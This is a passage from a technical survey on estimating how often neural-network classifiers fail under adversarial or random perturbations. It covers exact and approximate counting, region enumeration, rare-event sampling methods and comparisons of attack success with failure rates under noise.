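Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box contains any violations and whether it contains any inputs that obey the rule. If there are no violations, the box's violation rate is 0%, and if no inputs obey the rule, it is 100%. If the box contains both, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took more than three hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

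The approximate method, CountingProVe, follows a single random path through the halves. It splits each box so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, then picks one side at random, with equal odds. Any particular violation remains after s splits with probability 2^-s, so multiplying the number left by 2^s gives the right total on average. A single run can still overshoot, so CountingProVe lowers each estimate by 1.4% and keeps the smallest of 350 runs, which leaves a probability below 1% that the result exceeds the true rate. Running the same procedure on inputs that obey the rule gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

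Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate one standard safety rule. CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate of one of them between 2.35% and 5.22%. These bounds are far more useful than a single counterexample, but testing 10,000 random inputs would estimate a rate of 3% to within half a percentage point, with 99% confidence, almost instantly. The method would be worth the time for violations too rare to find by sampling, but none of the reported rates were that low.

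### Counting in binarised networks

Counting goes further in binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every unit has two possible outputs. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) translates such a network into a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial inputs. Its tool, NPAQ, passes the formula to an approximate counter. The counter adds random conditions that each keep about half of the solutions, lists the few that remain, and doubles their number once for every condition. With the default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence.

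The networks had 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and some were tested on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 black or white pixels. Flipping up to two pixels produces 5,051 possible images. For a network with 76% accuracy, an average of 561 of these (11.1%) were adversarial. With exactly five flips, the same network's rate was 22.3%. A count of 561 can therefore represent a serious failure rate, even though it is far smaller than PARADE's count of 10^573, which was a share of only 10^-1574.

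NPAQ's robustness results are less impressive computationally. Even five flips give only 75 million images, and a computer could run networks this small on all of them, whereas NPAQ exceeded its 24-hour limit on 17 of 30 images for the deepest network. NPAQ has a clearer advantage in the paper's other applications, such as testing for hidden triggers planted during training, where there are up to 2^96 possible inputs.

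The counts can also be used to check adversarial training. Baluta and colleagues trained four networks further with two such defences and recounted after one and five rounds. The number of adversarial inputs within two flips rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Many of the differences are smaller than the counter's tolerance, so this is weak evidence that the defences made things worse. Still, there is no sign of the large reduction one would hope for.

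A bug in a counting program can make its counts wrong. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a counter that also outputs a proof for a separate program to check. It gave fully checked answers to 86% of their counting questions, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and was 218 times faster. The checking also exposed a bug in their solver. However, binarising an ordinary network generally changes which inputs it gets wrong, so none of these counts apply to the networks in the earlier sections.

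### Listing the regions

For ordinary networks, recent work aims to list regions that together cover most of the inputs with a given outcome. PREMAP keeps the part of a box where the linear limit proves the outcome, instead of requiring a smaller box. In the two-input example, the first limit proves that every point with 2a + b below 1.5 is adversarial, and these points fill half of the square. If PREMAP then splits the square where the ReLU switches on, the network is linear in each piece, and the method finds the whole adversarial region, which is three quarters of the square.

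Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended this to convolutional networks that classify 32 × 32 images. An attacker may fill a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels with any colours, and so controls up to 108 values. The goal was to find, within ten minutes, a proof of harmlessness for at least 90% of the patterns that are in fact harmless. On traffic signs, their version met this goal in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP.

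Björklund and colleagues estimated the volumes from random samples, in which most patterns left the label unchanged. But a run that stops at 90% can leave a tenth of the patterns undecided, so it can't prove that failures are rarer than about one in ten. The method can also weight some patterns more than others, which turns the volume into a probability under a chosen noise distribution.

Other methods replace strict proof with a probabilistic guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) uses random samples to label boxes of inputs as safe or unsafe, and limits the share of wrongly labelled inputs in each box. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) takes candidate boxes from hundreds of small decision trees and tests each box with about 1,379 random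 inputs. If all of them have the desired outcome, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of the box does too. On a flight-control task, this method covered 90.1% of the target inputs with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, which allows no exceptions, covered 78.7% with 1,002 regions in 656 seconds.

The theorem that guarantees the decision-tree method's coverage is of little use for images. Even with four inputs, it requires more than a billion training samples at the paper's settings. The experiments used 20,000 and measured coverage by sampling. If every target region is at least ten grid cells wide, the guaranteed coverage is a fraction of 0.41 with four inputs and 10^-298 with 3,072. The paper leaves out image networks on the grounds that boxes of pixel values mean little to a person.

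*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses enumeration to train networks meant to certify which states of a controlled system are safe. During training, the method lists regions where the certificate may break its conditions, samples states from them, and checks each state exactly before using it. A region that includes some harmless states only wastes samples, but a missed region leaves violations uncorrected. PARADE, in contrast, can ignore errors outside its box but must exclude every correctly classified image from it, because a single one would make the proof impossible.

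## Statistical estimation: measuring the failure probability under a stated noise distribution

Counting adversarial inputs, or listing the regions they fill, is feasible only for small networks or a limited number of inputs. Sampling works on a network of any size because it only requires running the network on randomly perturbed copies of an image. The result is an estimate, not a proof, and it applies only to the noise distribution sampled.

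### Counting failures in random samples

Plain Monte Carlo draws N disturbed inputs z₁, z₂, …, z_N from the noise distribution, counts those with a margin score of zero or more, and divides by N:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(zᵢ) ≥ 0]

On average this equals the true failure probability p, whatever the shape of the adversarial set and however many pixels the image has. A single run is off by a typical amount of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

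relative error ≈ 1/√(N·p).

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures turn up, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. Since N samples produce N·p failures on average, where p is the failure probability, that takes about 10,000 samples if p is 1% and about 10^8 if p is one in a million.

Whether it is practical to run 10^8 samples depends on the network. Webb and colleagues took about an hour to run 5 million samples through a DenseNet, an image network with roughly two million parameters. At that speed, 10^8 samples would take about 20 hours for each image, and measuring a probability of 10^-12 to the same precision would take more than 2,000 years.

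Random sampling gives an upper bound on the failure probability p even when no sample fails, but a failed attack gives no such bound, however long it ran. The chance that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N (because ln 20 is about 3). After N samples without a failure, you can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For example, three million samples without a failure put p below about one in a million at the same confidence level.

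Too few samples usually make a network look safer than it is. Suppose the failure probability is one in a million and you draw 100,000 samples. About 90% of such runs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero, while the rest give an estimate at least ten times too high, so the estimates are correct only on average. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on testing self-driving vehicles, warns that the rarity of failures leads to dangerous underestimates of their rate, which are extremely hard to detect.

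### Multilevel splitting

Rare-event estimation gets around the shortage of failures by breaking one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones. Webb and colleagues adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. With their usual settings it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the noise distribution and compute each one's margin score.
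2. Set a level at the score that the top 10% of the inputs reach.
3. Delete the other 90% and replace them with random copies of the survivors.
4. Move each of the 10,000 inputs by up to 1,000 small random steps, so that the copies drift apart. Reject any step that takes the margin score below the level. Accept the others at rates that keep the inputs distributed like noise that happened to land above the level.
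5. Return to step 2. When the new level would be above zero, set it to zero instead, record the share of inputs that reach it, and stop.

The failure probability is the product of the recorded shares:

P(failure) = P(r ≥ L₁) × P(r ≥ L₂, given r ≥ L₁) × … × P(r ≥ 0, given r ≥ L_last)

If five rounds each keep 10% and then 30% of the inputs reach zero, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. The surviving inputs are all misclassified, so a nonzero estimate proves that an adversarial example exists. These inputs are a sample of the errors that the noise tends to cause, whereas an attack tends to find the error that is easiest to reach.

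The amount of computation grows with the number of rounds, which rises by only one each time the failure probability falls by a factor of ten. The table shows how much computation these settings would need if the random steps made the copies fully independent. In that case, the squared relative error is 9/10,000 for each factor of 0.1.

| Failure probability | Network runs with splitting | Relative error | Plain samples for the same error |
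|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2 × 10^7 | 5% | 4 × 10^5 |
| 10^-6 | 5 × 10^7 | 7% | 2 × 10^8 |
| 10^-9 | 8 × 10^7 | 9% | 10^11 |
| 10^-12 | 10^8 | 10% | 10^14 |

With these settings, splitting takes more computation than plain sampling when failures are as common as one in a thousand. When the failure probability is 10^-12, plain sampling would take nearly a million times more computation than splitting.

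Webb and colleagues checked splitting against a formal verifier. The test network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. It comes with 500 properties that a verifier can prove or disprove, of which the network violates 172 and satisfies 328. Splitting gave an estimate of zero for all 328 and found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain Monte Carlo with 10^10 samples took three minutes and found no violation for eight of the 172. By the 3/N bound, the failure probability for each of those eight is probably below 3 × 10^-10.

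For MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, there was no verifier to compare with, but the estimates matched plain Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough for it to measure. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images and needed more random steps for similar accuracy. The DenseNet estimates also matched, and each took five to fifteen minutes to compute.

If the network never fails under the noise, the levels approach some negative number forever. Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate drops below a chosen floor and report zero. In one experiment the floor was e^-250, or about 10^-109. If an image's only errors filled 10^-1574 of its perturbation set, the share calculated earlier for one of PARADE's regions, the estimate would be zero even though an attack might find one of those errors. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the distance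 to the closest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

That experiment also followed an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1. Across 50 test images, the typical failure probability under uniform noise of radius 0.2 fell during training. Under noise of radius 0.3, it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. Measuring only at the radius used in training would not have revealed this rise.

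### Testing against a limit

A safety requirement usually sets a limit, so it may be enough to decide whether the failure probability is below some critical value p_c. Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*, distinguishes two errors in this decision. The only dangerous one is a false positive, which means certifying a network whose failure probability is above p_c. A false negative means refusing to certify a network whose failure probability is below p_c.

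Baluta and colleagues, who introduced adversarial density, built such a test on plain Monte Carlo. The test is sequential, so it examines the evidence as samples arrive and can stop early when the answer is clear. But *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) points out that the number of samples the test needs is proportional to 1/p_c. For p_c = 10^-10, the 3/N bound already requires 30 billion samples per image without a failure.

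Their alternative, Last Particle, is a form of splitting that can work with as few as two inputs. In each round it deletes the input with the lowest margin score. It then copies a surviving input and moves the copy at random, rejecting any move that takes the copy's score below the deleted input's. If the replacements are independent draws, each deletion multiplies the remaining probability by a random factor whose distribution is known exactly. The negative logarithm of that factor averages 1/N, where N is now the number of inputs kept.

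With two inputs, reaching a probability of 10^-10 takes about 46 deletions on average, since 2 × ln(10^10) is about 46. The number varies between runs, so the test requires 64 deletions without an error before it certifies an image. The chance of certifying an image whose failure probability is above 10^-10 is then at most 1%. At 40 random moves per replacement, the test takes about 2,600 network runs instead of tens of billions.

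The 1% guarantee depends on the replacements being independent. Tit and colleagues prove that the test approaches this condition as the number of moves grows. In practice they used 20 to 40 moves, and with two inputs, each replacement starts as a copy of the other input.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a complete verifier on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks also used to test CountingProVe. They ran it on 225 combinations of network and safety rule, with p_c set to 10^-50. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had shown to be unsafe. They attribute the nine errors to p_c being too high, and report that ten runs gave identical decisions.

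If the estimates are right, these networks have real violations with probabilities below 10^-50. The networks have five inputs, so a cube-shaped region that rare would span about one ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that the sampler missed larger regions. Splitting moves towards inputs with higher margin scores, so it can miss a pocket of errors surrounded by low-scoring inputs, and repeated runs can miss the same pocket.

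On MNIST, the comparison was with DeepPoly, the verifier that PARADE uses. DeepPoly can fail to prove true claims. The noise was uniform, and p_c was 10^-35.

| ε | Images DeepPoly proved safe | Images the test certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

Many of the images in the last column that lack a proof may still have adversarial examples. For example, the linear model described at the start would pass this test because random noise causes an error with probability below 10^-42, but FGSM easily finds adversarial examples for it.

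The test was also applied to ImageNet networks, with about 1,000 to 1,500 network evaluations per image. With p_c = 10^-15 and ε = 0.02, it certified 71 of 100 correctly classified images for MobileNet and 81 of 100 for ResNet-50. Plain Monte Carlo with 1,400 samples and no failures could only have shown that the failure probability was below 0.2%.

### Adding gradients without losing count

Both splitting methods treat the network as a black box and move inputs in random directions. In an image with thousands of pixel values, few of these directions raise the margin score much, so in 2023 Tit and colleagues used gradients to guide the sampler. A hard cutoff such as "reject anything below the level" provides no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a gradual penalty.

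The penalty depends on the shortfall V(z), which is how far the margin score is below zero. It equals −r(z) for a correctly classified input and 0 for an error. For each value of a parameter β, the sampler aims at a tempered distribution, whose density is proportional to

p(z) · e^(−βV(z))

where p(z) is the density of the noise. At β = 0 this is the noise itself. As β grows, inputs with a large shortfall become less likely, until only errors remain. Let Z(β) be the average of e^(−βV) under the original noise. Z(0) is 1, because every term in the average is 1. When β is infinite, e^(−βV) is 1 for an error and 0 for everything else, so Z is exactly the failure probability.

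Getting from one end to the other takes a series of small increases in β. For each increase,

Z(β_new) / Z(β_old) = average of e^(−(β_new − β_old)·V) over inputs drawn at β_old.

Multiplying these ratios gives the failure probability. Suppose half of the current inputs have a shortfall of 1 and half have a shortfall of 2. Raising β by 0.5 gives them weights of 0.61 and 0.37, so the ratio for this stage is their average, 0.49.

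A selection step then adjusts the set of inputs to the new β. It always keeps the input with the smallest shortfall, and it keeps each of the others with a probability that falls as its shortfall exceeds the smallest by more. In the example, an input with a shortfall of 2 is kept 61% of the time. Copies of the kept inputs replace the discarded ones. The sampler chooses each increase in β so that the weights don't become too uneven, because otherwise a few heavily weighted inputs would determine the whole ratio.

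Next come the Hamiltonian moves, which work like a ball rolling over a landscape. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the height of the landscape at the point x is

U(x) = βV(x) + ‖x‖²/2

so the low ground is where an input is both close to an error and likely under the noise. Each input gets a random push. Over several short steps, the gradient of U changes its momentum and the momentum changes its position. The sampler then compares the total energy H, which is U plus half the squared momentum, before and after the roll. It accepts the new position with probability

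min(1, e^(H_before − H_after))

and otherwise returns the input to where it started. A simpler variant, called Langevin sampling, takes a single step per move. For uniform noise, the method works with Gaussian numbers behind the scenes and converts each of them to a number between −ε and ε.

PGD uses gradients too, but it ends at a point that depends on its step size and number of steps, and it doesn't record how likely that point was. The sampler uses the gradient only to propose moves. Its random push and acceptance rule keep the inputs distributed according to the noise and the current penalty. The product of ratios then records how much probability remains at each stage, which lets the sampler estimate the failure probability.

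Tit and colleagues first tested the sampler on a linear model, for which the half-space formula gives the true failure probability. They ran each method 200 times at each setting and counted a gradient calculation as two network runs. At a failure probability of 10^-6, the gradient methods were more accurate than the black-box ones when few network runs were allowed, but the advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. At 10^-12, the gradient methods were clearly better even with more runs. A linear model favors these methods because its gradient points directly toward the errors from every input.

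The MNIST experiments are a fairer test. Under uniform noise of radius 0.15, splitting needed at least 500 moves per round before its average estimate agreed with the reference value, while the Hamiltonian sampler needed 10 and its estimates varied much less between runs. With fewer moves, splitting greatly underestimated the failure probability. The reference value came from a long run of the Hamiltonian sampler, so all runs of that sampler, including the reference, could share an error. But the black-box methods converged to the same value when they had enough moves.

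For ImageNet, Tit and colleagues used one image for each of two networks. On MobileNetV2, splitting again tended to underestimate the failure probability. On ResNet-18, it gave zero even with its largest budgets, while the gradient methods found a nonzero probability. This shows that a black-box sampler can wrongly estimate zero on a network the size of ResNet-18, but two images are too few to judge how well the method works on ImageNet in general.

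### Starting from an adversarial example

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to decide where to draw samples when estimating the failure probability. Importance sampling draws from a distribution that produces many failures, then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability density under the stated noise distribution to its density under the sampling distribution.

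The linear case shows how the weights turn a common event back into a rare one. Measure all distances in standard deviations of the noise, and suppose that the nearest error is d = 4.75 from the clean image. The failure probability is then Φ(−4.75), or about one in a million. If we centre the Gaussian noise on that nearest error instead of the clean image, half of the samples fail. Let t be how far a sample lies from the clean image in the direction of the nearest error. Dividing the real density by the shifted one gives the weight

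w = e^(−‖z‖²/2) / e^(−‖z − x*‖²/2) = e^(d²/2 − d·t)

where x* is the nearest error and the clean image is at zero. A failure right on the boundary, at t = 4.75, gets a weight of 1.3 × 10^-5. One that lies a full standard deviation beyond it gets 1.1 × 10^-7. Correctly classified samples count as zero, and the average over all samples is exactly Φ(−4.75). About 540 samples are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with 10^8 for plain Monte Carlo.

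The figure of 540 samples is right only if the attack found the nearest error. If it instead found one on the same flat boundary but a distance b to the side, the weights also vary with each sample's sideways position, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about e^(b²). At b = 3, the number rises from 540 to about 5 million. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so the error it finds will often be well to the side of the one nearest in L2 distance.

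Tit and Furon tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and acknowledge that it can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. The sideways error suggests one reason. If the centre is off by just 0.01 standard deviations in each input value, b² is 0.0001 times the number of values. This increases the number of samples needed by 8% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet network that takes 224 × 224 colour images has 150,528 input values, so the number of samples grows by a factor of more than 3 million. Webb and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension, and Karim Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), describes the same difficulty for traditional reliability methods in general.

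A missed failure region is worse, because it can't be detected from the output. Suppose the linear network has a second half-space of errors in addition to the one at 4.75, on the opposite side of the clean image and at a distance of 4. The failure probability is then 3.3 × 10^-5. But if the attack found only the errors at 4.75, a sample centred there lands in the other region about once in 10^18 draws. The estimate stays at one in a million with an apparent error of 10%, although the true value is over 30 times higher. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method relies on the attack being effective.

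You can reduce the risk of missing failure regions by attacking from many starting points, targeting every wrong label, and centring some samples on each error found. Bai, Huang and colleagues study an importance sampling scheme based on dominating points, which are the most likely failures in different parts of the error region, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Drawing some samples from the original noise also helps, but it only finds regions common enough to turn up in plain sampling.

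Engineers used this approach for structures and machines long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They look for the most probable failure point, which under Gaussian noise is the error nearest to the clean input. The first-order reliability method (FORM) estimates the failure probability without sampling, by applying the half-space formula to that point's distance from the clean input. A second-order version corrects for the boundary's curvature. *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the defence company Thales, implements FORM, importance sampling and plain Monte Carlo for neural networks. It can use adversarial attacks to search for the most probable failure point.

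### One image or the whole test set

All of these estimators measure a local failure probability, for noise around one image. Averaging over images gives a global probability. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) defines such a global risk, in which each input has its own distribution of corruptions. Tit and colleagues note that plain Monte Carlo is good enough to estimate this risk, because a few fragile inputs dominate the average and make it large.

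For example, suppose that ten out of 1,000 images each have a failure probability of 10% and the other 990 each have one of 10^-9. The global failure probability is 0.1%. If the 990 images became a thousand times more likely to fail, the global figure would rise only to 0.1001%. The global figure is useful to an operator who wants to know how often a camera system will err over a year of varied scenes, but it is of little help to someone whose camera points at the same scene all day.

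Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also measure a whole dataset at once, but they measure the size of the errors instead of how often the label changes. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs many times and calculate θ, the 95th percentile of the network's mean squared error. For classifiers, they use a similar score based on the predicted probabilities. For an MNIST network with 97.9% accuracy, θ reached twice the noise-free error when the noise's standard deviation was 0.15 times each pixel's usual standard deviation.

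θ is an average over all images, so a low θ doesn't limit the failure probability of any particular image. Levene and Harris also propose an index for comparing datasets, but it compares only the shapes of the error curves, after rescaling them all to the same height. It ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths from the year as the most robust of five, although that network's θ reaches twice the noise-free error at a noise level of only 0.055. The heart-disease network, whose θ stays below twice the noise-free error up to a noise level of 1, ranks fourth.

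### Defending the noise distribution

A wrong noise distribution can cause a much larger error than too few samples. In the linear example, the boundary was 4.75 standard deviations away. If the real noise is 20% stronger than assumed, the boundary is only 3.96 standard deviations away, and the failure probability rises from one in a million to 38 in a million. Reducing a 10% sampling error would help little when the noise level is this uncertain.

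The shape of the distribution matters too, especially when a few pixels decide the label. Suppose an error requires one particular pixel to move by 2ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε can never cause it. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation causes it with probability 0.03%. If the label depends equally on thousands of pixels, the two kinds of noise have nearly the same effect, because the sum of many small independent changes is close to Gaussian either way.

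Most of these experiments also assume that the noise changes each pixel independently. Independent changes largely cancel, as in the coin-flip example at the start. A change in lighting shifts all the pixels together, so its effects don't cancel in the same way, and an estimate made with independent noise may be of little use for predicting failures under it. Measurements from the actual camera would best justify a noise distribution, but the image experiments described here use textbook distributions.

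Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue that the true distribution is almost never known and that a wrong choice gives overconfident results. Their measure, NPPR, looks for the noise distribution that makes the network fail most often, among all those in an allowed family:

NPPR = lowest value, over all allowed noise distributions, of P(the network gives the right label)

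Each noise distribution is built from a mixture of several Gaussians. A small network sets the mixture's parameters and can take the image, the label or both as input. The mixture produces coarse patterns, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and squeezes into the allowed limit. Training adjusts the small network to lower the classifier's accuracy. The procedure resembles a white-box attack, except that it outputs a noise distribution instead of a single adversarial example.

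The table converts their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into failure rates among correctly classified images. For the ordinary network, each pixel value could change by at most 16/255. The last column gives an attack success rate, which is a fraction of images, not of noise samples.

| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise (NPPR) | AutoAttack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
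| Ordinary | 2.8% | 4.7% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.16% | 0.22% | 4.4% | 48.5% |

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, made the ordinary network fail 16.4% of the time. The failure rate can therefore differ almost sixfold between familiar kinds of noise, and the learned noise caused failures more often than any of them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also say that fixed noise becomes uninformative after adversarial training, because every network's robustness gets close to 100%. The networks look alike partly because the results are reported as success rates rather than failure rates. Under uniform noise, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 99.84% and a larger network scored 99.97%, so their failure rates were 0.16% and 0.03%, a fivefold difference that would matter to an engineer.

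Anyone using NPPR still has to defend an assumption, because its value depends on which distributions are in the allowed family. If the family contained every distribution within the limit, the worst one would put all its probability on a single adversarial example, and NPPR would equal worst-case robustness. The gap between 23.7% and 100% in the table exists only because the mixture can't concentrate that far, or because training didn't find the worst mixture.

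Training seems not to have found the worst noise distribution. A distribution that depends on both the image and the label can always ignore the image, so its worst case must be at least as bad as that of a distribution that depends on the label alone. But with seven Gaussians in the mixture, the noise that used both caused failures 23.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the noise that used only the label. Taking the image features from a ResNet-50 also lowered the failure rate found for the same ResNet-18 to 13.6%. A low failure rate under learned noise, like a failed attack, may therefore only mean that the search missed a worse case.

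## Side-by-side comparisons: attack success against failure rates under noise

An attack and a noise test can use the same images and changes of the same nominal size. If attack success were a good guide to failures under noise, the images and networks that do badly on one test would also do badly on the other.

### Random changes of the same size

Rossolini made this comparison on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10. For each correctly classified image, the random search drew up to 700,000 changes of size ε and counted the image as broken if any of them caused an error. This rule favors the random search, since an image with a failure probability of one in a million has an even chance of counting as broken. Even so, the search broke far fewer images than the attacks did and matched them only at large ε.

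By the 3/N bound, an image with no errors in 700,000 draws probably has a failure probability below about four in a million. So at small ε, attacks succeed on many images for which random changes of the same nominal size almost never cause an error. We would expect this from the half-space fit of Ford and colleagues.

### Noise that leans towards the attack

Rossolini also measured what happens between these two extremes, using noise that favours the attack's direction. Let v be the attack's change scaled to an L2 length of 1, and let z be a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each pixel value. The disturbance is

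ξ = κ·v + z, rescaled so that its size equals the attack's.

At κ = 0 the noise has no preferred direction, and as κ grows the noise approaches the attack. The share of these disturbances that cause an error is called the directional perturbation risk (noisy risk in the paper's first version). Rossolini estimated it from 256 draws for each of 2,000 ImageNet images, and chose κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, where D is the number of pixel values in an image. Here D is 150,528, so κ is about 19.7.

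The table gives the results for ResNet-50 under the L-infinity norm at ε = 4/255. The last column converts κ into the typical angle between the noise and the attack.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average risk at κ = 19.7 | κ at which the average risk reaches 25% | Angle at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 | 84° |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 82° |
| MI-FGSM (FGSM repeated with momentum) | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 | 82° |
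| PGN (adds noise and seeks flat regions) | 100% | 6.1% | 67 | 80° |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 69° |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 58° |

PGD with 20 steps makes the network misclassify every image, but noise biased slightly towards PGD's changes causes an error only 1.5% of the time. FGSM succeeds on fewer images, yet noise biased towards its changes causes errors six times as often.

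The noise-aware attack is Rossolini's own. In each of its ten rounds, it averages the gradients of ten noisy versions of the current change and steps in the resulting direction, to find a direction in which many nearby changes also cause errors. It needs 100 gradient calculations per image, compared with 20 for the longer PGD run, yet it succeeds less often on some networks. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, it succeeded on 78.2% of images, compared with 99.7% for 20-step PGD. The noise-aware attack's risk score on ViT-B was 4.5%, the same as FGSM's.

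### A small lean is a large shift

Rossolini argues that noise at the reference κ is still close to ordinary random noise, because the shift of 19.7 is small beside the random part, whose length is about 388. But the resulting disturbance points about 87 degrees away from the attack, and in 150,528 dimensions a random direction is typically within 0.15 degrees of perpendicular to any given line. The disturbance's three-degree difference from perpendicular is therefore about 20 standard deviations.

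Suppose that the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack's direction, and that an image fails half the time at κ = 19.7 under the L2 norm. Under undirected noise (κ = 0), it would fail with probability of about 10^-86. Even if the image failed half the time at κ = 5, that probability would be only about three in ten million. So a risk of 10.6% at the reference κ doesn't mean that undirected noise causes errors anywhere near 10.6% of the time.

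To support the reference κ, Rossolini ranked images by their risk at each κ and compared that order with the order at κ = 0. The two orders agreed fairly well up to the reference κ and diverged quickly beyond it. However, rankings can agree even when the underlying probabilities are very different. With flat boundaries, for example, the order would be the same at every κ, but the probabilities would differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Rossolini also ran the ImageNet ranking test at ε = 16/255, four times the limit in the table. Even at κ = 0, the noise was chosen for mathematical convenience rather than derived from a camera.

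Under the L-infinity norm, the rescaling also makes the noise weaker than the attack. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, but Rossolini's noise is a Gaussian pattern scaled so that its largest value equals ε. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian numbers is usually about 4.6 standard deviations, so a typical pixel value moves by only about a fifth of ε. Noise spread uniformly between −ε and ε would be 2.7 times as strong.

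This weak noise may explain why the crude attack scored so well. At the reference κ, the disturbance moves the image only about 1% as far in FGSM's direction as FGSM does. The score therefore depends mostly on how fast the network's loss rises close to the clean image, which is where FGSM takes its gradient. PGD adjusts its direction along the way, so its final change may be the most damaging at full length but not over the first 1% of the distance. Rossolini takes the low scores as evidence that PGD finds narrow regions of error, but they may show only that PGD's final direction is a poor one for very short moves. Adding noise to the full PGD change, without shrinking it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

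An average risk of 1.5% can include images with very different risks. At κ = 5, the images with a risk near 100% were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence, while confidently classified images had a risk near zero. At κ = 20, the high risks spread to more confident images on ResNet-50 but stayed mostly among the uncertain ones on ViT-B. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that radiology images near a model's certainty threshold are more sensitive to both attacks and random noise. Low confidence may help to identify the images at risk from noise, although an attack can also cause errors on confidently classified ones.

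### Training against attacks, training against noise

Comparing networks also tests whether training a network to resist attacks makes it fail less often under noise, and whether training it against noise protects it from attacks.

A network can be highly accurate under random noise and still have almost no resistance to attacks. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tolerate most disturbances instead of all of them. Their method applies random changes to each training image and trains on the average loss over the worst of them, such as the worst 10%. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the resulting network was right on 93.8% of clean images and 93.8% of images with random noise, but on only 0.7% of images under PGD. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy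 was 94.8% under noise and 3.1% under PGD.

*PRBench* (Zhang et al.) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually reduced failures under noise as well, often by more than training on noise did. The table shows five of its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. Training perturbations were limited to 8/255, or about 0.03, and the noise was uniform within the stated radius. The failure rates cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The last two columns are the success rate on those images under noise multiplied by the clean accuracy, so they ignore the few misclassified images that noise corrects.

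| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Failures, noise 0.03 | Failures, noise 0.12 | All images right, noise 0.03 | All images right, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 1.3% | 31.7% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
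| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

(AT-PR is a form of adversarial training aimed at noise, described below.)

An attack succeeds on every image for the ordinary network, but noise within the same limit causes an error only 2.4% of the time. The contrast is sharper for the PGD-trained network. AutoAttack breaks about 45% of the images that network classifies correctly. Even if every noise failure occurred on those images, they would fail under noise of radius 0.03 only about 0.8% of the time on average.

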